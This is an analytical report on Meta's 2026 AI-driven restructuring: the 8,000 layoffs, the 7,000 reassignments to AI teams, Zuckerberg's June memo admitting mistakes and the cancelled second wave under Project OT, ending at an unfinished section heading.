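# Zuckerberg's June 2026 admission of mistakes in Meta's AI restructuring

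## Meta's job cuts and reassignments of May 2026

In June 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told employees in an internal memo that the company had "made mistakes" while reorganizing its workforce around artificial intelligence (AI). Three weeks earlier, on 20 May, Meta had laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. It had also moved about 7,000 others into new AI teams, often without giving them a choice.

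Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, is based in Menlo Park, California. It began as Facebook in 2004 and renamed itself Meta in 2021, when Zuckerberg was promoting virtual reality as the company's future. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, $196 billion of it from ads, and counted 3.58 billion people using its apps on an average day in December. Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and similar hardware, brought in $2.2 billion that year and lost $19.2 billion.

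Meta reported a headcount of 78,865 as of 31 December 2025, up 6% from a year earlier. Its headcount includes laid-off employees until they formally leave, which can be months after they stop working, so the published figures lag behind the cuts.

### Earlier layoffs

Meta's first major layoffs came in November 2022, when Zuckerberg announced by email that the company would cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13% of its workforce. BetaNews' *Mark Zuckerberg lays off 13% of Meta's workforce (11,000 employees)* reproduces the email, in which he wrote, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." Another 10,000 people lost their jobs in 2023, which Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*).

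Later rounds were smaller. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told staff to expect an "intense year" and announced performance-based cuts (Bloomberg, 2025). About 3,600 people lost their jobs in these cuts, according to the Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg admits mistakes in leaked memo after Meta layoffs*. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* describes a further cut of nearly 600 jobs in the AI division in October 2025, which Meta confirmed to CNBC. In January 2026 Meta laid off about 1,000 people in Reality Labs. In March it laid off about 700 across at least five divisions, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders Surviving Meta Staff to Have Fun* (2026).

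Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Meta has cut more than 30,000 people since 2022, including those cut in May 2026, while IBTimes UK gives a total of roughly 25,000. The lower figure cannot be right, because the 2022, 2023 and May 2026 rounds alone add up to 29,000. The smaller rounds described above bring the total to about 35,000.

### The announcement

Reuters reported in March 2026 that Meta was preparing large layoffs. Meta confirmed them to employees on 23 April in a memo from Janelle Gale, its chief people officer. Business News Orange County's *Meta is laying off 10% of its entire staff next month* (2026) carries the full text. Gale wrote that Meta would lay off around 10% of its staff on 20 May and close about 6,000 unfilled roles. Her reasons were efficiency and the need to offset "other investments". Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI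 spending*, read "other investments" as an allusion to Meta's spending on AI.

Gale also wrote that she would normally have settled more details before announcing the plan, but it had leaked. As a result, employees knew for 27 days that about one in ten of them would lose their jobs, but not which ones. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to NPR that the published memo was accurate (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*).

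Gale sent a second memo on Monday 18 May, two days before the layoffs. In it she set out the transfer of 7,000 employees to new AI teams and the removal of management posts across the company. She wrote that many parts of Meta could now work with fewer layers and smaller teams. HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs* describes the memo, which Reuters had seen.

### 20 May

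The first emails went out in Singapore at 4 a.m. local time on Wednesday 20 May. Employees in Britain, the United States and elsewhere also got theirs early in the morning, local time, in what The American Bazaar (2026) describes as three waves. Meta wrote to both work and personal addresses, as it had in earlier rounds. Gale had told staff to work from home that day, which left the offices mostly empty, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On Monday, some employees had collected free snacks and laptop chargers from the offices in case they lost their jobs that week. Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed to NPR on Wednesday that the company had notified everyone affected (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026).

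Laid-off employees in the United States received 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, so someone with five years at Meta would get 26 weeks. Meta also promised to pay for 18 months of health insurance under COBRA, the US law that lets people stay on a former employer's plan, usually at their own expense. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Gale told an internal meeting the company had tripled this part of the package. The payments technology firm Block had recently given its laid-off staff 20 weeks' pay plus one week per year of service, and six months of health cover. On pay alone, Meta's terms were better for anyone with more than four years at the company and worse for newer staff. Gale wrote that packages outside the United States would be similar but vary by country.

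People who received the email stayed on the payroll after that day. Fox Business' *Meta lays off nearly 1,400 Washington employees in latest tech workforce cut* reports, citing the company's filing with the state, that those in Washington kept their pay and benefits until their termination dates, the earliest of which was 22 July, nine weeks after the email. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

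### Who lost their jobs

Meta has published no breakdown of the 8,000 by job or country. The best evidence on jobs comes from the notices it had to file in California and Washington, which cover 4,665 people, or 58% of the total. IBTimes UK's *Meta Layoffs Reveal Managers And Engineers Paid The Highest Price For AI* gives the counts used to calculate the shares below. The second row covers individual contributors, the industry's term for employees who manage nobody.

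| Role | Jobs cut in California and Washington | Share of the 4,665 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of all kinds | more than 1,400 | about 30% |
| Software engineers, individual contributors | nearly 1,000 | about 21% |
| Data scientists | 419 | 9% |
| Product management | 301 | 6% |
| Marketing | fewer than 100 | about 2% at most |
| Sales | fewer than 50 | about 1% at most |

Nearly half of the managers ran software engineering teams. The filings do not show how many managers Meta employed in the two states, so the rate at which managers lost their jobs cannot be calculated. Still, it was probably higher than the rate for other staff, because managers made up 30% of the cuts and are unlikely to have made up that much of the workforce there. Gale had also announced that management posts would go. The small numbers for sales and marketing are weaker evidence, because Meta does much of its engineering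 in California and Washington, and the count leaves out sales staff who lost jobs in other states or abroad.

Washington state accounted for 1,395 of the jobs cut. *Meta lays off nearly 1,400 Seattle area employees* (Halverson and Boyanton, 2026) lists 699 people at an office in Bellevue, 259 at two offices in Seattle, 206 in Redmond and 231 who worked remotely. Many of the same offices had already lost staff that year. The January cuts at Reality Labs eliminated 331 jobs in the Seattle area, and the March cuts eliminated more than 160.

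Figures for other countries are incomplete. In Singapore, Meta cut more than 100 jobs, according to former employees cited in *Meta cuts 8,000 jobs, including more than 100 in Singapore* (Salim, 2026). Meta did not answer questions about the number. *What's happening to Meta* (Williams, 2026), citing *Wired*, reports that the company planned to cut 33 of its 116 jobs in Italy, or 28%. That would be almost three times the global rate, but the number was provisional because Meta first had to consult the unions and the authorities.

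How Meta chose whom to lay off is in dispute. On 13 July, 26 of the affected employees sued the company in federal court in Oakland, California. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that Meta relied on internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and dashboards that showed how much each person used AI tools. Employees on medical or parental leave cannot build up a score on such measures, and the plaintiffs argue that Meta made no allowance for this. All 26 had taken protected leave. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Twenty-six cases out of 8,000 cannot establish a pattern without figures for how many people on leave Meta laid off and how many it kept.

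### The transfers

The 7,000 reassigned employees went to four new units. Two, Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator, were to develop AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little human direction. Meta wanted agents that could do work its staff were then doing. Central Analytics was to measure productivity and provide analysis for the agents' development. Gale promised to give details of the fourth unit, Enterprise Solutions, later.

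Much of the work in Applied AI Engineering was making training data, the examples from which an AI model learns. The data included puzzles, computer code and recordings of people using their computers. The unit had around 2,000 members by 20 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some employees called joining it a "draft" because Meta had told managers that participation was not optional, but those who joined were safe from the layoffs.

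The figure of 7,000 reassignments is less firmly established than the figure for the layoffs. Reuters reported it from Gale's memo, and an unnamed person familiar with the plan gave NPR the same number. Meta's spokespeople said publicly only that the company was moving "thousands of employees" to business priorities. Some of the transfers had already taken place before 20 May.

### What "20% of the workforce" means

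Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026. In its results for the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported that the reduction affected "approximately 8,000 employees". News reports differ on whether the number was "about" or "more than" 8,000. Gale's memo gave only a percentage, 10%, which would be 7,887 people based on the December headcount.

Reports of the overhaul often use a second and larger number. Paul (2026), in *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*, wrote for Reuters that the layoffs and transfers together were hitting about 20% of the workforce. By the time of the June memo the figure had reached headlines: Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, has the overhaul reshaping 20% of Meta's staff. Both percentages follow from the headcount at the end of 2025:

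- Layoffs alone: 8,000 / 78,865 = 10.1%
- Layoffs and transfers: (8,000 + 7,000) / 78,865 = 19.0%

With the headcount of 77,986 that Meta (2026) reported for 31 March, the last count before the cuts, the results change only slightly, to 10.3% laid off and 19.2% laid off or reassigned. The "20%" is thus 19% rounded up. Of the 15,000 people it covers, a little over half lost their jobs and the rest moved to different roles at Meta, so reading 20% as the share laid off roughly doubles the true figure. The 6,000 closed vacancies should not be counted in either percentage, since nobody held those jobs.

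Meta's headcount of 75,472 on 30 June still included the 8,000 laid-off employees, most of whom the company expected to drop from the count by the end of September. The total was only 3% below the March figure and so understates the size of the layoffs. Without those 8,000, Meta had about 67,500 employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez had estimated in May that about 71,000 would remain, which matches the December headcount minus the layoffs. That estimate was some 3,500 higher because the headcount was already falling for other reasons, including the cuts of January and March.

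### Timeline, January to August 2026

- January: Meta lays off about 1,000 people in Reality Labs.
- March: Meta cuts about 700 more jobs, and Reuters reports that far larger layoffs are coming.
- April: Meta starts tracking employees' computer activity to help build AI agents.
- 23 April: Gale announces that about 10% of staff will go and that Meta will close 6,000 vacancies.
- 29 April: Meta reports first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, up 33% in a year.
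- 18 May: Gale tells staff about the transfer of 7,000 people to AI teams.
- 20 May: Meta lays off about 8,000 people; Zuckerberg writes that he expects no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.
- 12 June: Reuters reports the memo in which Zuckerberg admits mistakes.
- 13 July: Twenty-six laid-off employees sue Meta over how it chose them.
- 22 July: The first formal departures from the May round begin in Washington state.
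- 31 August: Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs under Project OT, its plan to rebuild teams around AI.

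## What Zuckerberg's June memo conceded and promised

Reuters reported the memo on Friday 12 June after seeing a copy, and Meta declined to comment. Paul and Babu's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* quotes four passages, 74 words in all, and paraphrases several others. No outlet appears to have published the full text, so Zuckerberg may have covered subjects that Reuters left out.

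Most later coverage repeats the Reuters report, and some of it goes further than the quotations support. Dunham (2026), in *‘We’ve made mistakes’*, called the memo a rare public admission, although Zuckerberg wrote it for employees and Meta did not release it. Dunham also wrote that Zuckerberg had told staff the disruption was not entirely avoidable, but Reuters quoted nothing to that effect.

In the reported passages of the memo, Zuckerberg admits mistakes, gives a short explanation, defends the way Meta shrank its teams, and offers several remedies.

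### The admission and the explanation

"Given the complexity of these changes," Zuckerberg wrote, "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more." In the passages Reuters reported, he did not list the mistakes or name anyone responsible.

Paul and Babu took "these changes" to mean Meta's reorganization of its workforce around AI. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), a Reuters story from the day before the layoffs, describes that overhaul as an attempt to center Meta's products and internal work on AI agents. The overhaul included the layoffs, the transfers and the removal of managers, so the admission could cover any of them.

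In the reported passages, Zuckerberg did not call the layoffs a mistake or say that Meta had cut too many people or the wrong ones, but he did not exempt the layoffs from his admission either. The only specific error he described was that Meta might have made some teams too small.

He predicted more mistakes in the second half of the sentence, which weakens the first half. Employees could not check whether Meta was repeating an error, because they did not know which errors he meant.

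Zuckerberg attributed the mistakes to complexity, but Meta created much of that complexity itself by announcing the layoffs, transfers and management cuts within four weeks. A company that does not yet know how many people a team needs once it has AI agents could reasonably expect to misjudge some teams, which is also a reason to go slowly. *The Pulse*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, similarly criticizes Meta for trying to shrink within a year through a large layoff and sudden reassignments while ignoring the effect on its teams.

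Zuckerberg also wrote that the world was changing "in ways that are out of our control". According to Reuters, he gave this as his reason for not wanting to "overpromise", just before repeating that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The remark limits what he was committing to and does not explain the earlier mistakes. He had made the same point in April, when, as Dunham reports, he told employees that he had no "crystal ball plan" for the next three years.

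### The defense: people could move back

Zuckerberg defended the smaller teams by saying that Meta had created new roles at the same time. He wrote that if the company had made mistakes in some places, "we could transfer some people back".

Suppose Meta thinks that five engineers with AI agents can do the work of a team of ten. If it lays off the other five and turns out to be wrong, it has to recruit and train replacements. If it moves them to another unit instead, it can bring back people who already know the product, which costs less.

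This works for the 7,000 people Meta transferred, but not for the 8,000 it laid off. A team could recover most of its members only if it had shrunk mainly through transfers, and Meta has not published figures showing how many teams shrank mainly through transfers rather than layoffs.

Even a transfer is only partly reversible. An engineer who returns after some months of writing puzzles for an AI model may find that the old team has new priorities or no longer exists. *The Pulse* names the loss of experience and skill as the main drawback of very small teams. People who transfer back bring their experience and skill with them, so a transfer is still much easier to undo than a layoff.

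The layoffs were not yet final when Zuckerberg wrote the memo. Laid-off employees in Washington state, for example, were to stay on the payroll until at least 22 July, so Meta could in principle have withdrawn some of the notices. Reuters reported no offer to do so.

The defense also leaves open why Meta had to lay anyone off. If new roles made it safe to shrink teams, the company could have created 15,000 of them. Zuckerberg had given the reason at a staff meeting on 30 April, when he tied the planned layoffs to AI spending. According to Quartz (2026), he said Meta had "two major cost centers", people and computing infrastructure, and that spending more on one left less for the other. Transferring employees doesn't free money for infrastructure, because Meta still pays them.

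The April and June statements are consistent with each other. Together, they indicate that Meta laid off 8,000 people to save money and kept 7,000 others within reach in case it had misjudged the size of its teams. Reuters's reporting on the June memo includes only the part about the 7,000. By the April reasoning, the layoffs could count as a success even if the teams struggled, because they would still have freed money for data centers and chips.

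Zuckerberg wrote that the new roles had "allowed" Meta to shrink its teams, which suggests that the roles came first. But according to Dunham, he had already described a strategy of "elevating individual contributors and flattening teams" on an earnings call in January. Flatter teams are not necessarily smaller, but by May Gale was presenting fewer layers and smaller teams as parts of the same change. The new roles probably made the plan less risky, but they are much less likely to have been the reason for it.

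### The remedies

Paul and Babu reported four remedies and Zuckerberg's restated expectation about layoffs. IBTimes UK adds that he offered staff access to permanent desks, because many shared desks in rotation. Few of these offers included anything employees could measure.

| What Zuckerberg offered in the June memo | Number or date reported |
|---|---|
| Other roles for employees reassigned to train AI models | None; Meta would try to find them |
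| Narrower management spans | None |
| Larger budgets for offsites and company events | None |
| A large hackathon | July 2026 |
| Access to permanent desks | None |
| No more company-wide layoffs expected | End of 2026 |

The expectation about layoffs has a date, but it is a forecast and leaves room for cuts within individual teams. Paul reported that when Zuckerberg first stated it in May, employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him.

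#### New roles

The offer of other roles mattered most to the people Meta had moved into making training data. Dunham, citing *Wired*, puts Applied AI Engineering at roughly 6,500 engineers, more than three times the approximately 2,000 who had joined by 20 May. Reuters described the offer as covering employees reassigned to train AI models, which excludes some of the 7,000 transferred employees because they had gone to units with other work.

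The offer is hard to reconcile with the defense, because Zuckerberg called the new roles "important" and in the same memo told people who had held them for a few weeks or months that Meta would try to find them something else. He was probably responding to engineers who disliked the work. The offer could also be the safety net in use, if Meta had kept these people so that it could move them again. But Reuters wrote of new roles, which need not be the old ones, and Zuckerberg did not say that any team had turned out too small. Meta later let engineers in the unit apply for other positions, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*.

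#### Management spans

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had noted concerns about managers overseeing more and more people and would scale the practice back. Applied AI Engineering reportedly had up to 50 individual contributors for each manager. A manager who met with each of 50 people for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours in those meetings. James Stanier, a technology executive whom Dunham quotes, said that at such a ratio the manager can no longer be the hub for communication, because sending every decision through one person creates a bottleneck.

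Assigning fewer engineers to each manager requires more managers, and Meta had just laid off more than 1,400 of them in California and Washington. A unit of 6,500 engineers needs 130 managers at 50 engineers each, but about 325 at roughly 20 each, the limit Tech Brew reports Meta later proposed. Some of the new managers would presumably have to come from among the engineers.

This was the clearest change of position in the memo. In January, Zuckerberg's stated strategy had been flatter teams. On 20 May he told employees that people appreciated having "less bureaucracy and management to navigate". Twenty-three days later, Reuters reported that he had promised to reverse part of that policy. He did not explicitly call it a mistake, but promising to reverse part of it was a stronger concession than a general statement that mistakes occurred.

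#### Events and spending

The remaining remedies were meant to improve morale. Meta would spend more on corporate events and team offsites, and would hold a hackathon. The hackathon also had a business purpose, because Zuckerberg wanted teams to work together on projects that used Meta's latest AI models. The events might help people who had lost close colleagues get to know new ones, but they would not reduce anyone's workload or change anyone's job.

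The investment Zuckerberg announced in the memo was for this team-building. Paul and Babu ended their report with a much larger sum as background, Meta's forecast of $125 billion to $145 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. Meta had raised the forecast to that level in April, before the layoffs, so it was not part of his response to the complaints. Reuters also gave the ratio of 50 to one as background and did not attribute it to the memo.

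Reuters also reported nothing from the memo about Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and clicks, which began in April. According to Tech Brew, the recording mostly continued after Meta proposed its other fixes.

### Comparison with the memo of 20 May

Zuckerberg's earlier memo, sent on the day of the layoffs, is much better documented. *New York Times* reporter Mike Isaac posted the full text on X that day, and the Indian news agency ANI reproduced his post. Republic World's *What Meta's CEO Mark Zuckerberg Wrote After Firing 8,000 Employees* also carries the text, which is about 385 words long. The two sentences Reuters quoted from its own copy match it word for word.

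Zuckerberg began by thanking the people who were leaving and wrote that he felt "the weight of that". He expressed optimism about Meta's products and about "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that would help each user pursue their own goals. But he wrote that "success isn't a given" and that the companies that led in AI would define the next generation. He presented the restructuring as a way to give talented people more impact and more ownership of their work. He did not mention the 7,000 transfers or the cost of AI, although he had used that cost to explain the layoffs three weeks before.

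Journalists disagreed about the memo's tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez called it "detached-sounding" and thought Zuckerberg had hardened since 2022. In the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Mark Zuckerberg sends another message to Meta employees*, a writer for TheStreet found it empathetic and less clinical than most layoff announcements. Both readings have some support in the text. Zuckerberg opened with sadness and gratitude and closed with gratitude, but in between he wrote mainly about Meta's prospects. "Unapologetic" would be more accurate than "detached", because he regretted the departures without suggesting that he or anyone else had done something wrong to cause them.

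A 25 May article in the Star-Telegram argued that the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 had corrected an earlier mistake, over-hiring, whereas in 2026 Zuckerberg was making a choice. In his June memo, he conceded mistakes in how Meta had carried out the overhaul but did not take back the choice itself.

Much of what seemed new in the June memo was already in Zuckerberg's May memo. In both, he used the phrase "as much stability as possible" and wrote that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. He had also foreshadowed the June admission in May, when he wrote that Meta "won't always get this balance right" between stability and a less bureaucratic company. The only past failing he acknowledged then was that Meta had not been as clear with its staff as it wanted to be.

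By June, Zuckerberg was describing the mistakes in the past tense and no longer limiting them to communication. He had also added the argument about moving people back and most of the remedies. The remedies were more useful to employees because they indicate what he thought had gone wrong: the training work, the number of people under each manager, and morale.

Zuckerberg was still much less specific than in November 2022, when he wrote "I got this wrong" in the email announcing that year's layoffs. In June 2026 he made the admission three weeks after the layoffs and wrote "we" instead of "I".

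## The larger plan and the promise of no more company-wide layoffs

On 20 May, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. Until the night before, Meta had been planning a second round for November. Reuters published the details on 26 August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Katie Paul, who had also covered both of Zuckerberg's memos, based the report on internal documents, posts and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

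### Project OT

Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan in January 2026 during their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would supervise the agents.

Some of the ideas predated the retreat. Chief data officer Alex Schultz and head of product Naomi Gleit had visited Asia in 2025 and admired startups there that were organized around AI. Meta had also tried very small product teams, and by October an internal guide was encouraging other teams to copy them, according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. Gleit told Reuters that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up, which may be true of the small teams, but Meta's leaders set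 the layoff schedule.

The plan had two waves, one in May and one in November. Meta would lay some people off, offer others roles in new units, close open positions, and push out people it considered poor performers. The May wave followed this outline closely.

### How large the cuts might have been

Two people told Reuters that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. A cut of that size would reduce a team of ten to four people, about the size of the pods that Meta wanted.

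In May, Meta laid off eight people for every seven it transferred. At that ratio, about three of the other six would have been laid off and three would have moved to other units, so a 60% cut to a team would have meant layoffs for roughly a third of it. The share would be lower if Meta counted unfilled posts as part of the team and closed some of them.

Reuters found a better guide to the total in an internal document, in which a human-resources executive projected layoffs as big as or bigger than those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut around 25% of its staff. A quarter of the December 2025 headcount is about 19,700 people. Meta laid off 8,000 in May, which would have left nearly 12,000 for November, or more if the cuts had exceeded 25%. But this was one executive's projection, and Meta dropped the November layoffs before deciding how large they would be.

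Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, guesses that Meta was planning to lay off 30–40% of the company, which is probably too high. At May's ratio of layoffs to transfers, Meta would have had to shrink nearly every team by 60% to lay off even 30%, and it told Reuters that it had left several major units out of the exercise. Orosz could still be right if Meta meant to rely much more on layoffs in November than it had in May.

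Orosz's reporting on what happened in May is more useful. He writes that some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with their workloads. He reports that about 10% of engineers lost their jobs, while infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work. If those figures are right, these teams lost two or three times as many engineers to transfers as to layoffs. This supports part of Zuckerberg's argument in June that Meta could correct its mistakes by moving people back, at least for engineering. But Orosz also found that some teams had lost the engineers who knew their systems best, so they would need those specific engineers back.

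### The March leak

Reuters had reported part of the plan in March, writing that Meta was considering laying off 20% or more of its workforce. Meta called the report "speculative", according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Internally, executives were asking senior managers to prepare their staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI.

The word "speculative" was defensible only in the narrow sense that Meta may not have settled on a number by March and never settled on one for November. But Meta had been working on the restructuring since January and confirmed the first 10% in April, so anyone who took the word to mean that Reuters had the story wrong was misled.

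The 20% in the March report covered only layoffs, which would have come to almost 16,000 people, while the 20% in later headlines also counts transfers. Meta laid off half as many people as Reuters had said it might, though the similar totals can make the May events look like confirmation of the March report.

In April, Reuters also reported that Meta was planning more cuts for later in the year, so employees who kept their jobs on 20 May had good reason to expect another round. Zuckerberg's memo that day was the first sign that there might not be one.

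### The night of 19 May

According to an internal document that Reuters reviewed, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts on the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave.

By then it was very late to change the May layoffs. The first emails went out in Singapore at 4 a.m. on 20 May, which was 1 p.m. on 19 May in California. If the document refers to the night in California, Meta had already begun notifying people when Zuckerberg made his decision. The November layoffs were still six months away, so he could cancel them without withdrawing any notices.

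Reuters could not establish why he did so. Paul described three pressures on him at the time: employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending.

Several outlets went further and blamed the technology. The Next Web opens its story by saying that Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan "when the technology did not deliver", but later notes that Reuters could not explain the decision. Engadget ran Shanklin (2026), *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, under a line saying that the plan's problem was that the AI "wasn't good enough".

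That explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it dates from after 19 May. The most widely quoted figures on the agents' output come from a post in June, and Zuckerberg did not tell staff until July that agents had developed more slowly than he expected. He may have known earlier, since infrastructure teams had raised concerns about reliability in March. Even so, he still moved thousands of people into AI work in the week of 19 May, including developing agents. He had not given up on the technology, though he may have decided it would not be ready by November.

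The investors' doubts are a weaker explanation. Zuckerberg told staff in April that money spent on people was money Meta could not spend on computing. By that reasoning, investors' worries about the cost of AI gave him a reason to lay off more people.

Employee anger fits the timing best. The morning after he dropped planning for a second wave of layoffs in November, Zuckerberg promised the remaining staff as much stability as possible, which he could hardly have done with those layoffs still planned. But this is an inference from the order of events, and all three pressures may have contributed.

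### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models. It also confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, with several qualifications.

Meta said the 60% applied only to scenarios for certain teams, and that several major units were not part of the exercise. It declined to say which teams were involved. In May, its spokesperson had also declined to tell NPR which teams were growing or shrinking. The scenarios always included the option of redeploying people instead of laying them off, and Meta said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

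Meta said in a written statement that it had asked some teams to assess the possible effects of redeployments, closed vacancies and cuts. It said the exercise had led it to move thousands of employees to new teams doing priority work. "Ultimately, we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," Meta said, adding that "it was never assumed we would." The company did not make Zuckerberg available for comment.

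The table compares the main findings with this reply.

| What Reuters reported | Reuters' source | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees | One planning document and three people | Described the aims as lower costs, new team structures and moving staff to priorities |
| Many teams might shrink by up to 60% | Two people | Confirmed for "certain teams", with redeployment as an option |
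| Layoffs might match or exceed the earlier 25% | One internal document | No response reported |
| Waves in May and November | Planning documents | Confirmed |
| Zuckerberg called off the November planning on 19 May | One internal document | No reason given |

Meta's qualifications are reasonable but limited. Asking managers to imagine a team at 40% of its size doesn't mean Meta has decided to shrink it that far, and a reader who saw only "60%" in a headline could easily have thought most of Meta's employees were about to lose their jobs. But Reuters had not reported a plan to cut 60% of the company. Its more serious finding was the projection of layoffs of 25% or more, and none of the coverage includes a denial.

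The statement also leaves out the 8,000 layoffs. Meta named only the thousands of transfers as the outcome of the exercise, although it had listed "cuts" among the things the teams were to consider. "Scenario planning" is also a mild term for the November wave, which had a date but no number.

According to Reuters, Zuckerberg stopped planning for the November cuts. Meta continued to redesign its teams, and by June at least 11 units had adopted the smaller structure. Reuters could not find out what further restructuring Meta was planning. Some coverage goes further than Reuters' evidence and suggests that Meta gave up on Project OT altogether. Outlook Business, for example, reports that the company shelved the transition before fully carrying it out.

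### What Zuckerberg promised

In the May memo, Zuckerberg wrote that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", and he repeated the point in June. This was an expectation rather than a commitment, and it did not rule out smaller layoffs in individual teams or further company-wide layoffs after 2026.

#### "Not expect"

Zuckerberg was predicting his own decision, so when he said he did not expect to order layoffs, he was describing his present intention and keeping the right to change it. He had good grounds for the forecast on 20 May because he had just called off the November planning, but he gave employees much less evidence for it. They would have had more reason to believe him if he had told them that he had stopped preparations for a second wave, but he would then have had to admit that the plan existed.

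#### "Company-wide"

The word "company-wide" leaves Meta free to cut individual teams, as it had done three times between October 2025 and March 2026. During the October cuts in the AI division, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Fortune (2025). Executives later gave similar reasons for smaller teams under Project OT. The January cuts at Reality Labs are usually reported as 1,000 jobs but may have been larger, as Futurism's *Grim Zucker* puts them at about 1,500.

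Futurism reports that the March cuts affected sales, recruiting and Facebook as well as Reality Labs, and that Meta described them as routine. The three rounds removed between 2,300 and 2,800 jobs in six months, roughly a third as many as the May layoffs. Meta could repeat all three without breaking its promise of no more company-wide layoffs.

The March round also shows that the line between company-wide and smaller layoffs is unclear. Zuckerberg is not reported to have said how many divisions layoffs would have to affect at once to count as company-wide. It is also unclear whether he meant to include dismissals for poor performance, which were part of Project OT.

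#### "This year"

The promise expires on 31 December 2026. Meta announced or made cuts in January of both 2025 and 2026, so a new round in January 2027 would fit its recent pattern without contradicting anything Zuckerberg wrote.

He has since given employees some reason to wonder about layoffs in 2027. In July he predicted that AI agents would bring benefits within three to six months, or between October and January. If he postponed the second wave because agents were not ready, that obstacle could be gone at about the time his promise expires. In an essay on the future of AI, he wrote that "company sizes may shrink", though he predicted plenty of jobs overall. Neither statement is a plan for layoffs, and no report of one for 2027 has surfaced.

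### Headcount since May and the outcome so far

The promise appears to have held through early December 2026. No company-wide layoff was reported in November, and one would be hard to hide. Reuters learned of the May layoffs two months in advance, and Meta had to file notices with the authorities in California and Washington. No cuts to single teams since September have come to light either, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because a team can lose a few dozen people without press coverage.

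Meta's published headcount runs through the end of September, when the company had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than the 78,450 it had reported a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

| Date | Headcount | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 78,450 | |
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | +415 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | −879 |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 | −2,514 |
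| 30 September 2026 | 66,775 | −8,697 |

Nearly all of the third-quarter drop of almost 8,700 employees comes from the 8,000 people laid off in May, who were still counted in the June figure. The rest of the workforce shrank by only about 700 people, or 1%, over the summer, or by somewhat more if some of the 8,000 were still counted at the end of September.

Meta's headcount is a net figure, so those 700 could reflect jobs left unfilled after resignations, small team cuts or both. The number rules out a large unannounced round that had taken full effect by September, but new hires may have hidden small ones.

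Meta's headcount fell by 11,675 over the whole year, and the May layoffs account for a little over two-thirds of that drop. The cuts in Reality Labs and other divisions explain part of the rest. Meta also closed 6,000 vacancies in the spring, which would have reduced hiring, and an unknown number of people resigned.

Meta's workforce shrank by about 12,000 people between December 2025 and the end of September 2026, a reduction well above the 10% it had announced. Layoffs on the scale the human-resources executive projected would have removed nearly 20,000, not counting people who left for other reasons, so calling off the November wave made a large difference.

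The year-end headcount, which Meta will publish in early 2027, will be a poor test of whether Meta kept its promise through the end of the year, because anyone laid off in November or December could still be included in the 31 December count. State filings would show a large layoff sooner.

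## The reassigned engineers and their managers

Zuckerberg's most specific promises in his June memo, new roles and fewer direct reports per manager, were to employees who had kept their jobs. Both promises responded to complaints that centered on Applied AI Engineering, the largest unit to receive transferred staff.

### The new units

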